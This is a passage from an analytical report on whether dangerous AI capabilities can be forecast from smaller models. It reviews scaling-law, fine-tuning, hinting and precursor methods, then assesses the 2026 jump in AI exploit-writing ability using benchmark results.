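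Differences between seeds can also create a misleading jump between sizes. Baherwani and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who found that on many tasks, models of the same size tend either to succeed reliably or to fail completely, and larger models succeed more often. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one size and 80% at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a threshold. Someone who trained a hundred of each would see the success rate rise from 20% to 80%, and might find intermediate rates at sizes in between.

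Larger models may be more reliable partly because they better retain what they learn from rare examples. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted new tasks into the training text of language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In a simpler experiment, small networks briefly learned a rare task after each example, then lost it as training on common tasks overwrote it. Large networks had enough capacity to retain it until the next example.

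In Huang and colleagues' theory, a network learns features in order of their usefulness, which depends on how often a task occurs and how much each feature helps with it. Larger networks learn more of these features. A dangerous skill that appears rarely in the training text might therefore be absent from small models, even if they could learn it from training aimed at that skill. Such a difference between large and small models is real whichever score is used, but it needn't be sudden.

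*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the workings of neural networks, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. That seems right. The review also says that researchers have not settled which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. Unusual internal statistics aren't enough to settle this. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, such as word length and the variability of a model's output, changed abruptly at the same time, but those measures are weak evidence of what the model can do.

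### Why the dispute does not settle the risk question

Even when scoring explains a jump, the all-or-nothing score may be the right one for assessing harm. CSET points out that a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that can't do it at all. For example, if an attack has ten steps that all have to work, a smooth improvement from 80% to 90% on each step still raises a model's chance of completing the attack from 11% to 35%.

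Other harms call for a different score. If an attacker can try again cheaply, a low success rate may be enough. At 11% per attempt, 20 independent attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. A skilled attacker might also do the one step that the model cannot, in which case partial success is already dangerous. An assessor should therefore choose the score by asking how the harm would happen, and use graded scores alongside it to see how close the model is getting. (Graded tests of software exploits apply this idea to a real case.)

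Finding a smooth curve after a jump also doesn't show that anyone could have forecast it. CSET notes that researchers devised the smoother scores for these tasks only after seeing the jumps. To forecast with such a score, an assessor would have to choose the right components of a task, predict how reliably the next model will perform each one, and know how the components combine. This is hard for addition, where the components are digits, and much harder for planning a biological attack, where there is no agreed list of components or good measure of each.

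Small errors in the forecast can also become large ones. Suppose a forecaster predicts 90% reliability on each of ten steps, give or take five percentage points. The chance of completing all ten then ranges from about 20% to 60%. Even if the trend in the components is smooth, the forecast of the outcome may be too imprecise for anyone to decide whether a safeguard is necessary. We can judge whether forecasters can do better with real models by how well existing methods have predicted scores in advance.

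### Checks for an assessor

The easiest check is to give partial credit to answers the testers already have. For a task with several steps, they can record how many steps the model completed and where it failed. If this measure rises steadily while the final score jumps, testers can track it in later models as an earlier warning sign. On multiple-choice questions, they should compare the probability the model gives the right option with the probability of guessing it, since an improved Brier score may show only that the model has become less confident.

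Before reporting that a smaller model cannot do something, testers should work out how high a success rate their test could have missed. Zero successes in 100 independent attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 3%. On a ten-step task with equally difficult steps, a 3% success rate could mean about 70% reliability on each step. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. If each attempt takes a lot of resources, testing the steps separately will usually be more informative.

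Developers can also train several small models of each size with different seeds and report how many succeed, because an average score of 50% may come from five models that succeed completely and five that fail completely. Testing copies saved during training will show whether the ability arrived gradually in each run. Few developers could afford to train a frontier model ten times, so assessors will usually have only one run for the largest models. If the small models split into successes and failures, frontier models could do the same on harder tasks, so one large model's failure would not prove that another of the same size will fail.

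## Forecasting a capability from smaller models

When every small model scores about zero on a test, a forecaster can't extrapolate from the scores. People who believe that emergence is foreseeable accept this, but they think a forecaster can measure signs of ability that the score misses. A small model that fails a test may still succeed once in ten thousand attempts, after some practice on similar problems, or when shown half of the solution. Each of these gives a number that changes while the official score stays flat. If that number follows a regular curve, the forecaster can extend the curve to a larger model and calculate when the official score will start to rise.

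Researchers have built several methods on this idea since 2023. They are directly relevant to premise 2 of the case for a separate class of risk, which holds that nobody can reliably forecast the capabilities of larger models. Most published results are backtests, in which researchers set aside scores they already have for a large model, forecast them from smaller models, and compare the two. Backtests are weaker evidence against the premise than forecasts made in advance.

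### Counting rare successes

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that OpenAI made in advance. The company first predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own computer code, using the scaling law

L(C) = aCᵇ + c.

Here C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because text can't be predicted perfectly. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, and the prediction was very close to the actual loss.

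Forecasting a capability was harder. OpenAI chose HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions and a program checks whether they work. The researchers estimated each small model's pass rate on a problem, meaning the share of its attempts that succeeded. They found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly follows a power law:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α·C⁻ᵏ,

where E stands for the average over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants.

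An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 1.8% of its attempts, and a model with ten times the compute solves it in 13.5%. The negative logarithms of these pass rates are 4 and 2, so a tenfold increase in compute halves the number. If this pattern holds, three more tenfold increases would bring it down to 0.25, so evaluators can use the two weak models to forecast a pass rate of 78% for a model with a thousand times the compute of the better one.

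OpenAI registered its HumanEval forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI published as a graph, was very accurate. OpenAI reported that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems. It did not quantify the errors.

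The method's main weakness is that nobody can measure a pass rate if the model never passes. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given enough attempts. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, testers need millions of attempts to measure its pass rate. That may be practical when a program checks short functions, but not when each attempt takes hours or a specialist has to grade it.

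OpenAI also reported that a trend reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Later work suggests that a thousandfold range is not typical. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a backtest on Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model that took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. The researchers fitted their scaling law only to models trained with less compute, and lowered the limit on that compute step by step. On their benchmark, forecasts were useful as long as the fit included models within about a hundredfold of the target's compute. Without those models, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

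### Pooling models and giving them practice

Few people outside the large companies can train a series of models to make a forecast. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used about 100 publicly released models. These models differ in design and training data, so their scores are scattered when plotted against compute. The researchers assume that a few underlying abilities account for a model's scores on all tests, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. A forecaster can then estimate the abilities from easy tests and use a smooth S-shaped curve to predict the score on a hard one. The researchers report that several supposedly emergent abilities follow such curves, and that scores on simpler tests precisely predict how well models such as GPT-4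 perform as agents that carry out tasks in several steps.

This approach still needs some models that do better than chance on the hard test, because otherwise the curve's position can't be fixed. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder case where every available model is still guessing. It found that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones.

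They describe a model's score with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score begins to climb, and A is the steepness of the climb. For instance, if B is 25%, E is 2.2 and A is 100 percentage points per unit of loss, a model with a loss of 2.3 scores 25% and a model with a loss of 2.0 scores 45%. The forecaster wants to know E for a model without fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues estimate it in stages:

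1. They take copies of a small model saved at different points in its training, which provide a range of losses.
2. They fine-tune each copy on different amounts of task data, often going down to a few hundred examples.
3. They fit a curve that relates the starting point E to the number of examples D, namely E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c.
4. They follow the curve back to the handful of examples that a tester would ordinarily put in a prompt, and read off E.

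They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a public family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used only the smallest model for the forecast and checked it against the other two. The four tests were MMLU, the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, common-sense questions, and judgements about whether sentences are grammatical. On all four, the predicted loss at which the capability starts to appear was within 0.1 of the true value.

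The forecasting range was short. When Snell and colleagues removed the more advanced copies of the small model from the fit, they could still forecast 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about twice on the other two tests. They compare this with OpenAI's thousandfold range and say it falls far short of what high-stakes uses may need. OpenAI's task was easier, though, because its small models could already solve its problems occasionally.

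A tolerance of 0.1 in the loss can also allow a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues tried their method on Meta's LLaMA 2 models and APPS, a difficult programming test. Even the version with 70 billion parameters scored only 0.16%. They forecast that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they estimated would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. So a difference of 0.15 in the loss corresponded to a model more than four times as large. Nobody could check the forecast, because Meta never trained a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

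Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It may speed up a change that would have happened anyway, or it may bring out an ability the model already had. An assessor should care which explanation is right. If a small model can do something dangerous after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, anyone who can fine-tune it has the capability now, and a forecast of when larger models will do it without fine-tuning comes too late.

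### Giving small models hints

A group at Stanford University changed the test instead of fine-tuning the model. Their paper, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), gives the strongest results so far for models that score close to zero.

A hint makes a problem easier by an adjustable amount, H. At H = 0 the test is unchanged, and the model gets more help as H rises. The researchers tried three kinds of hint, including truncation and masking. With truncation, the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution, so H = 0.4 means the first 40%. With masking, the prompt includes the whole solution with some words blanked out at random, and H is the share of words left visible. They removed the final answers from the solutions because a model could otherwise copy them.

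The third kind of hint, logit mixing, uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The researchers add the teacher's logits, multiplied by H, to those of the model they are testing. Suppose the model gives the correct digit a logit of 1 and a wrong digit 3, while the teacher gives them 5 and 1. Without a hint, the wrong digit has the higher logit, but at H = 1 the correct digit has 6 and the wrong one 4. At very high values of H, the teacher's logits effectively determine the whole answer, so all models perform equally well.

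They mainly tested Delphi, a series of models that share one training recipe and range from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations of training compute. Without hints, Delphi models score near zero on GSM8K until about 10²² operations. When the researchers showed them half the words of each solution as a hint, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards scored above 7%. Scores rose smoothly with longer hints and with more compute, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at each hint length.

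The researchers therefore fitted a single formula to all the scores together, which they call the floored sigmoid:

score(C, H) = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

C is now the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so C = 20 means 10²⁰ operations. The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The score rises between the levels B and A, and F is a floor that keeps the forecast flat until the ability emerges. The constants β₁ and β₂ determine how much compute and help each contribute. The formula assumes that their ratio is the same everywhere, so a given amount of help is always worth the same increase in compute.

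An invented test shows how the method works. Let A be 1 and let B and F be 0, and suppose that the scores follow

score = σ(2C + 8H − 46).

| Training compute | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.005% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.03% | 1.8% | 50% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 98% | almost 100% |

A forecaster who has only the three smaller models and a test of 200 questions will see almost no correct answers in the column without hints, but can recover the formula from the columns with hints. The forecaster converts each score p into ln(p/(1 − p)), which undoes the sigmoid. In the last column this gives −2, 0 and 2, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 2. In the row for 10²⁰, going from H = 0.5 to H = 1 raises the value from −2 to 2, so a full unit of H adds 8. Matching any one of the scores then requires a constant of −46. Setting C = 23 and H = 0 gives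 σ(0), a forecast of 50% for a model with a thousand times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

Small errors in these constants greatly change the forecast. If the forecaster gets the unhinted value at 10²⁰ right but measures the effect of compute as 1.8 or 2.2 instead of 2, the forecast for the large model becomes 35% or 65%.

The method did well on real models. The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ operations, scored 25.9% on GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast this score to within 3 percentage points using logit mixing and models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations. An ordinary scaling law they fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when they added models trained with up to 10²² operations.

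In another of their comparisons, the ordinary law's forecast is too high, but it uses only the three smallest models, and the target used at least 5,600 times as much compute as any of them. When nearly all the scores are close to zero, many S-curves fit them about equally well, so an ordinary forecast can be too high or too low. The worst case involved Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on AIME, an American mathematics competition. From the two smallest models, the ordinary law predicted nearly 100% for the version with 32 billion parameters, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

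Across five model families and three tests (GSM8K, AIME and the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam), hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. In the main set of 19 comparisons, which used truncation and masking, the hinted forecast for the largest model was more accurate than the ordinary one 17 times.

For most of these forecasts, the researchers averaged the results from truncation and masking. Over more than a tenfold increase in Delphi's compute, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low and truncation alone gave ones that were much too high, so the errors largely cancelled. They may not cancel in another model family. Logit mixing had a mean error of 3.3 points on Delphi and a largest error of 6.6, but it needed several training runs per size. With the original models, nearly all of which came from a single run at each size, the mean error was 10.2 points.

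The kind of hint also matters, because a useful hint has to leave part of the work to the model. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a hint that gives the correct answer with probability H. Whatever the value of H, a model that scores zero unaided then scores exactly H, however close it is to solving the problems on its own. The researchers prove that hints of this type can't improve a forecast.

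These results are the best evidence that emergence is foreseeable, but they are backtests. The researchers chose their formula after seeing how scores behaved across whole model families, including the largest models, which may make the errors look smaller than they would be in a real forecast. The accurate forecast on Delphi also covers only one training run of one large model, and a second run of the same size might have scored a few points differently. That model used about a third of GPT-3's training compute, so nobody has yet shown that the method works for today's frontier models.

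Hints of these kinds also require a worked solution for every problem, which is easy to provide for school mathematics. But for a dangerous task, an assessor would have to write down in detail how to do it, and if no human has managed the task, there may be no solution to write down. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that testers could hint an agent by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the agent finish. They have not tried this, and they did not study safety tests.

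### Forecasting during a training run

A developer can also forecast a model's performance from earlier stages of its training. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give the model expert solutions and record how well it predicts each token from the ones before it. The model doesn't have to produce its own answer, and one that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right steps when it is shown the earlier ones.

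They calculate 80 measures from these predictions. One is how often the model's first guess matches the expert's token, with extra weight on rare tokens. In their experiments, such measures followed smooth curves during training, and forecasts of later scores across an 18-fold increase in compute had about half the error of existing methods. Separately, they combined the measures to rank 18 models on reasoning tests excluded from the fitting. These rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for rankings by ordinary loss on web text. The best single measure had a correlation of only 0.54, so the method depends on how the measures are weighted. The researchers learned the weights from other tests for which they already had scores.

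Forecasts can also use changes inside the network, because some abilities depend on an internal mechanism that forms in stages, and an early stage can serve as a warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, as Baherwani and colleagues did. Induction is the skill of copying the continuation of a repeated string. The attention head that attends to the previous token usually forms before this skill appears. Howe calls such a head a precursor and used the time it appeared to forecast when induction would follow.

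He trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The networks acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, and the networks developed it in almost exactly the same order as they later acquired induction. A rule based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, by which time the change was already under way.

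Howe also trained networks that could not learn induction, so that he could count false alarms. He trained some on text without repetition and gave others only one layer, which is too few to learn induction. Neither group set off an alarm, and the precursor never formed in the networks trained without repetition. He then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction, and all ten networks that could not learn induction set off the alarm. The false alarms disappeared when the alarm required both the precursor and an early improvement in copying.

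Under Howe's final rule, the ability arrives at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm goes off, with a range from 1.11 to 1.36. If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the ability should appear around step 5,950, and between steps 5,550 and 6,800. Howe fixed this rule before testing it on five new networks, and all five fell inside the range. An earlier version, which added a fixed number of steps, succeeded in 19 of 20 cases across two tests. When he halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training, the gap between precursor and ability more than doubled, so the earlier version would have failed there.

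This is one researcher's work, and he registered his predictions in his own public repository rather than with a third party. He acknowledges that he forecast only one simple ability, in very small networks, and that researchers already knew its precursor. Nobody knows of a precursor for most of the capabilities that worry assessors. A frontier developer also has only one run of its largest model and no matching runs in which the capability cannot form, so it could not measure the false-alarm rate in the same way.

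### Where the forecasts go wrong

All-or-nothing scoring makes multiple-choice results hard to forecast, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces a further difficulty to the wrong options. A model gets a question right only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than every wrong one. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that the next model will give the correct option a probability of 40%. The model will get the question right if the other 60% is split evenly among three wrong options, but not if one of them gets 45%. The forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change. The researchers found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options change together as compute grows, and they think scaling laws for the wrong options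 might be possible.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often ordinary forecasts work for downstream tasks, meaning anything people want a model to do apart from predicting text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that as few as 39% of the tasks in that study scaled reliably. On the other tasks, scores may jump, fall as models grow, or fall and then recover, as they did on Hindsight Neglect.

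The 39% figure seriously weakens the claim that capabilities are generally foreseeable. It counts less against the newer methods, because hints are meant for tasks on which ordinary scaling laws have nothing to fit. But three mathematics and question-answering tests are too few to show how the figure would change if everyone used hints. It might rise a lot, or hinted forecasts might also fail on tasks where performance falls and then recovers.

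Some forecasts fail because the small models were trained carelessly. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. They trained models with between 4 and 34 million parameters under many settings, kept the best result at each size, and tried to fit a scaling law for the loss. They could see no law with 4 combinations of settings per size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. About 8% of combinations came close to the best possible loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28% for models with 134 million.

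Even with careful tuning, their forecasts of the loss were reliable only over about a tenfold increase in model size. Beyond that, the forecast depends more and more on the part of the loss that compute cannot remove, and small models provide very little information about its size. Two fits to different samples of the same small models gave similar forecasts for slightly larger models but diverged at larger sizes. The researchers therefore advise trusting a scaling law mainly near its data. OpenAI's accurate forecast of the loss over a ten-thousandfold range in compute shows that a developer can do better with a well-controlled series of models, though OpenAI has published too little about those models for outsiders to learn why.

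### What every method needs

The methods differ greatly in how much warning they give. Training compute has grown about tenfold every 1.2 years, according to the estimate by Kearns, and this allows a rough conversion of each range into time:

| Method | Range | Time for compute to grow that much | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare successes, OpenAI | 1,000-fold | 3.6 years | Small on most of one coding test, no figure given |
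| Rare successes, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* | About 100-fold | 2.4 years | Grows quickly beyond this range |
| Fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues | 2- to 4-fold | 4 to 9 months | Within 0.1 of the true loss threshold |
| Hints with a teacher, van Adrichem and colleagues | 1,000-fold | 3.6 years | Under 3 points on one test |
| Expert solutions, Patel and colleagues | 18-fold | Within one training run | About half that of earlier methods |
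| Internal precursor, Howe | Last sixth of the time before the ability appears | Within one training run | 24 of 25 new runs inside the forecast range |

The times assume that the next model differs from the last only in scale. Most methods that extrapolate from smaller models depend on this, because they assume that the small and large models share a training recipe. The exception is Ruan and colleagues' pooling method, which allows for different recipes but has to estimate how efficiently each model family turns compute into ability. For the other methods, a change in the training data is a particular problem. According to Lourie and colleagues, the link that Du and colleagues found between loss and scores holds across model designs and sizes but breaks when the data change. Snell and colleagues saw this effect in two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. On MMLU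 and the common-sense questions, the second version rose above chance at a higher loss than the first. Their method correctly predicted which version would rise above chance first on MMLU, but only after they repeated the whole procedure on small models trained on the new text.

Frontier developers change more than the text. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested many released models on AIME, and their results show how much a new recipe can do. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored about 13%. Qwen3, the next generation from the same company, reached about the same score with 0.6 billion parameters, and 65% with 4 billion. A forecaster with a perfect scaling law for Qwen2.5 would have expected 13% to take a model some fifty times larger than it did. The hinted forecasts all stay within one generation, predicting a large Qwen3 model from small Qwen3 models, for example. They therefore don't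 show that anyone can forecast one generation from the one before it. (Trends across released models are another way to attempt that.)

A developer can partly solve this problem by training a fresh series of small models whenever it changes the recipe. This works best if the change has the same effect at every size, which may not always be true. For example, a new kind of post-training might help only models that are already good enough to learn from it. The small models would then show no benefit, and the forecast would be too low. Snell and colleagues raise a related concern that fine-tuning on limited data may not do much to improve a model's ability to combine many skills, which agents have to do.

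Every method also starts from a named task, and nearly all need a test for it. OpenAI needed a program that could check Python functions, van Adrichem and colleagues needed solved problems, and Howe needed to know which mechanism to watch. Where these conditions hold and the recipe stays the same, premise 2 is too strong. People have forecast some capabilities over a large increase in scale, including one that the small models hardly showed. For dangers that an assessor has listed and can test, the reasonable response to repeated scores of zero is to try hints or fine-tuning before calling the capability unpredictable.

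Better forecasting methods don't help with a kind of danger that nobody has foreseen, even if the underlying capability improves smoothly with scale. The language models that Ganguli and colleagues asked to predict reoffending got better at it gradually as they grew. A forecaster could probably have estimated the largest model's accuracy from smaller ones, but only if somebody had thought to test the smaller models on this task.

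## Judging a real case: software exploits in 2026

Most software contains vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that could let an outsider do something the software's owners never meant to allow. An exploit is a working method of using one. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that wrote exploits far more successfully than earlier models. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair their software first.

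This case is a good test of the claim that large models gain dangerous capabilities nobody foresaw, because we can compare the new model's results with what a careful forecaster would have expected. Anthropic had already run some of the same tests on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February. Other organisations had been measuring how fast AI was improving at cyberattacks.

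### How large the jump was

Opus 4.6 found flaws in one part of the web browser Firefox, and Mozilla, the browser's developer, then repaired them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times.

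The 181 figure counts successful attempts, which may have involved far fewer different flaws. The target imitated one part of the browser and lacked several defences that protect real users. The experiment is good evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at this task, but not that 181 attacks would have worked on the real browser.

ExploitGym, a benchmark from researchers at four universities and institutes, covers far more software. It contains 898 flaws that developers have already fixed, and the model has two hours to exploit each one, with some standard defences switched off. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 successes for Opus 4.6 and 157 for Mythos Preview. The totals rise to 36 and 226 if they include exploits that used a different flaw from the assigned one.

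The improvement was about ninetyfold on Firefox but tenfold or sixfold on ExploitGym, depending on what counts as success. Ratios like these are very sensitive to the weaker model's score when it is close to zero. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded four times on Firefox instead of twice, the ratio would have halved. The ExploitGym percentages are easier to interpret. Its developers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow a full exploit, so Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly 27% of those and Opus 4.6 on under 3%.

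Anthropic employees ran both models in both experiments, and the company had an interest in the outcome. But outside testers also found a large improvement.

### Whether partial progress gave a warning

A full exploit is an all-or-nothing result, so some of the jump could come from the scoring. If an exploit took ten equally hard and independent steps, for example, the rise on ExploitGym from 1.7% to 17.5% of all flaws would require an improvement from only 66% to 84% on each step. To check this, an assessor can compare the full successes with tests that also record partial progress:

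| Test | What the score counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 browser flaws | Full exploits | 0 | 21 |
| Anthropic's crash test, about 7,000 starting points | Crashes in the two mildest of five grades | About 250–275 | 595 |
| Same test | Crashes in the most severe grade | 0 | 10 |
| Simulated company network, 10 attempts | Full takeovers | 0 | 3 |
| Same network | Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

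The results on the simulated network look the least sudden. The network belongs to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take the network over. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the new model was the first to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. With so few attempts, all three successes would have gone to Mythos Preview about one time in ten even if the two models had been equally good. The average share of the attack completed is more informative, and it rose from half to about two thirds.

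This measure did give some warning. AISI's published results for seven earlier models on its simulated networks had already shown that models were getting further into the attack. A model that can complete half of an attack on its own is a reason to prepare for one that can complete all of it.

ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, shows a more abrupt change. It divides exploit writing into 16 abilities, and a program checks which of them a model has demonstrated. The abilities form five tiers, from reaching the flaw to taking full control. Cheng and colleagues report that every model they tested could reach the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress in the middle tiers. They call the next tier a "capability cliff". Mythos Preview was the only model to pass it reliably, doing so for more than half of the flaws.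 No other model produced a full exploit under the same conditions, although one produced two when run with its own special software.

A tester using this ladder in February would have noticed that Opus 4.6 had reached a tier that earlier models hadn't. That would have been a useful warning, but the tester couldn't have told from it that another model would reach most of the remaining tiers two months later. Nobody had the ladder in February, because ExploitBench appeared only after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

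Anthropic regularly has its models look for ways to crash about a thousand open-source programs and grades the worst crash from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 only once and never went higher. Mythos Preview roughly doubled the number of mild crashes and reached grade 5 on ten programs. A tester who watched the lower grades would have seen some of the improvement, but very little sign of the ten severe cases.

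The two successes on Firefox were another possible warning, because OpenAI's method for GPT-4 used rare successes of this kind to make forecasts. But two successes give only a very rough estimate of the rate, since a model whose true average was anywhere between about 0.2 and 7 successes could plausibly have produced them. The method also needs measurable rates from several models.

Partial scores therefore explain only part of the jump. On the network, the first full takeovers reflect a steady improvement in the number of steps completed. On the two exploit ladders, Mythos Preview reached levels that Opus 4.6 had rarely or never reached.

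### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and the evidence for a jump in finding flaws is much weaker. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding them. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and that all of them were real. A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

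Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites a claim by the security start-up AISLE that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This only partly supports the view that the skill was already widespread, because recognising a flaw that someone else has found may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

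The curl project is a harder test because its code, which programs use to transfer data, is among the most heavily checked in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that weren't real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. However, curl is only one project, and it may have few flaws left for any model to find because other tools had already searched it thoroughly.

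The recent rise in the number of serious flaws that software companies disclose could reflect a better model, greater effort or both. Epoch AI counted about 2,500 from 21 large organisations in July 2026, five times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and people who search harder find more flaws even with the same tools.

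Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them is probably mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of how serious a flaw is. This conclusion fits the evidence, and it means that AI could already find flaws well before April. Because that ability is dangerous when combined with the ability to exploit flaws, an assessor who knew how well Opus 4.6 found them had good reason to watch closely for improvement in exploiting them.

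### Comparing the model with earlier trends

A capability can jump and still arrive when forecasters expected it. AISI's forecasts used time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI mostly uses 80%. It then fits a curve to the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d),

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time.

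AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and had revised it to 4.7 months by February 2026. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in the same period, then substantially exceeded both trends.

The trend was reasonably stable before April, but the new models did not fit it. In AISI's own data, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single earlier model was left out. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, had estimated a fairly similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 in a study with ten security professionals, The Decoder reported.

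AISI can't say by how much, because its tasks were too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. When a model never fails, testers can't tell whether its limit is 12 hours or 100. AISI also had little data on how long these tasks take humans, so their stated lengths are uncertain.

Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a single index, fitted a straight line to the progress since early 2025, and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. A forecaster who extended the line would have expected a model this good in about November 2026, or July at the earliest. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

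All-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain this lead, because the index uses partial progress for ExploitBench and AISI's networks. But Epoch AI built the index in June, after the model had appeared, so nobody had published this particular line as a forecast. Much of the lead also comes from a few recent benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Older tests could no longer distinguish the best models, which for a while made GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview look about equal.

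The results were also confusing because testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. An early one was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. AISI also saw a difference between versions. A newer version took over the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and was the first model to complete a second network, which the earlier version had failed to complete. An assessor who treats a model's name as a fixed level of capability can miss a jump between versions.

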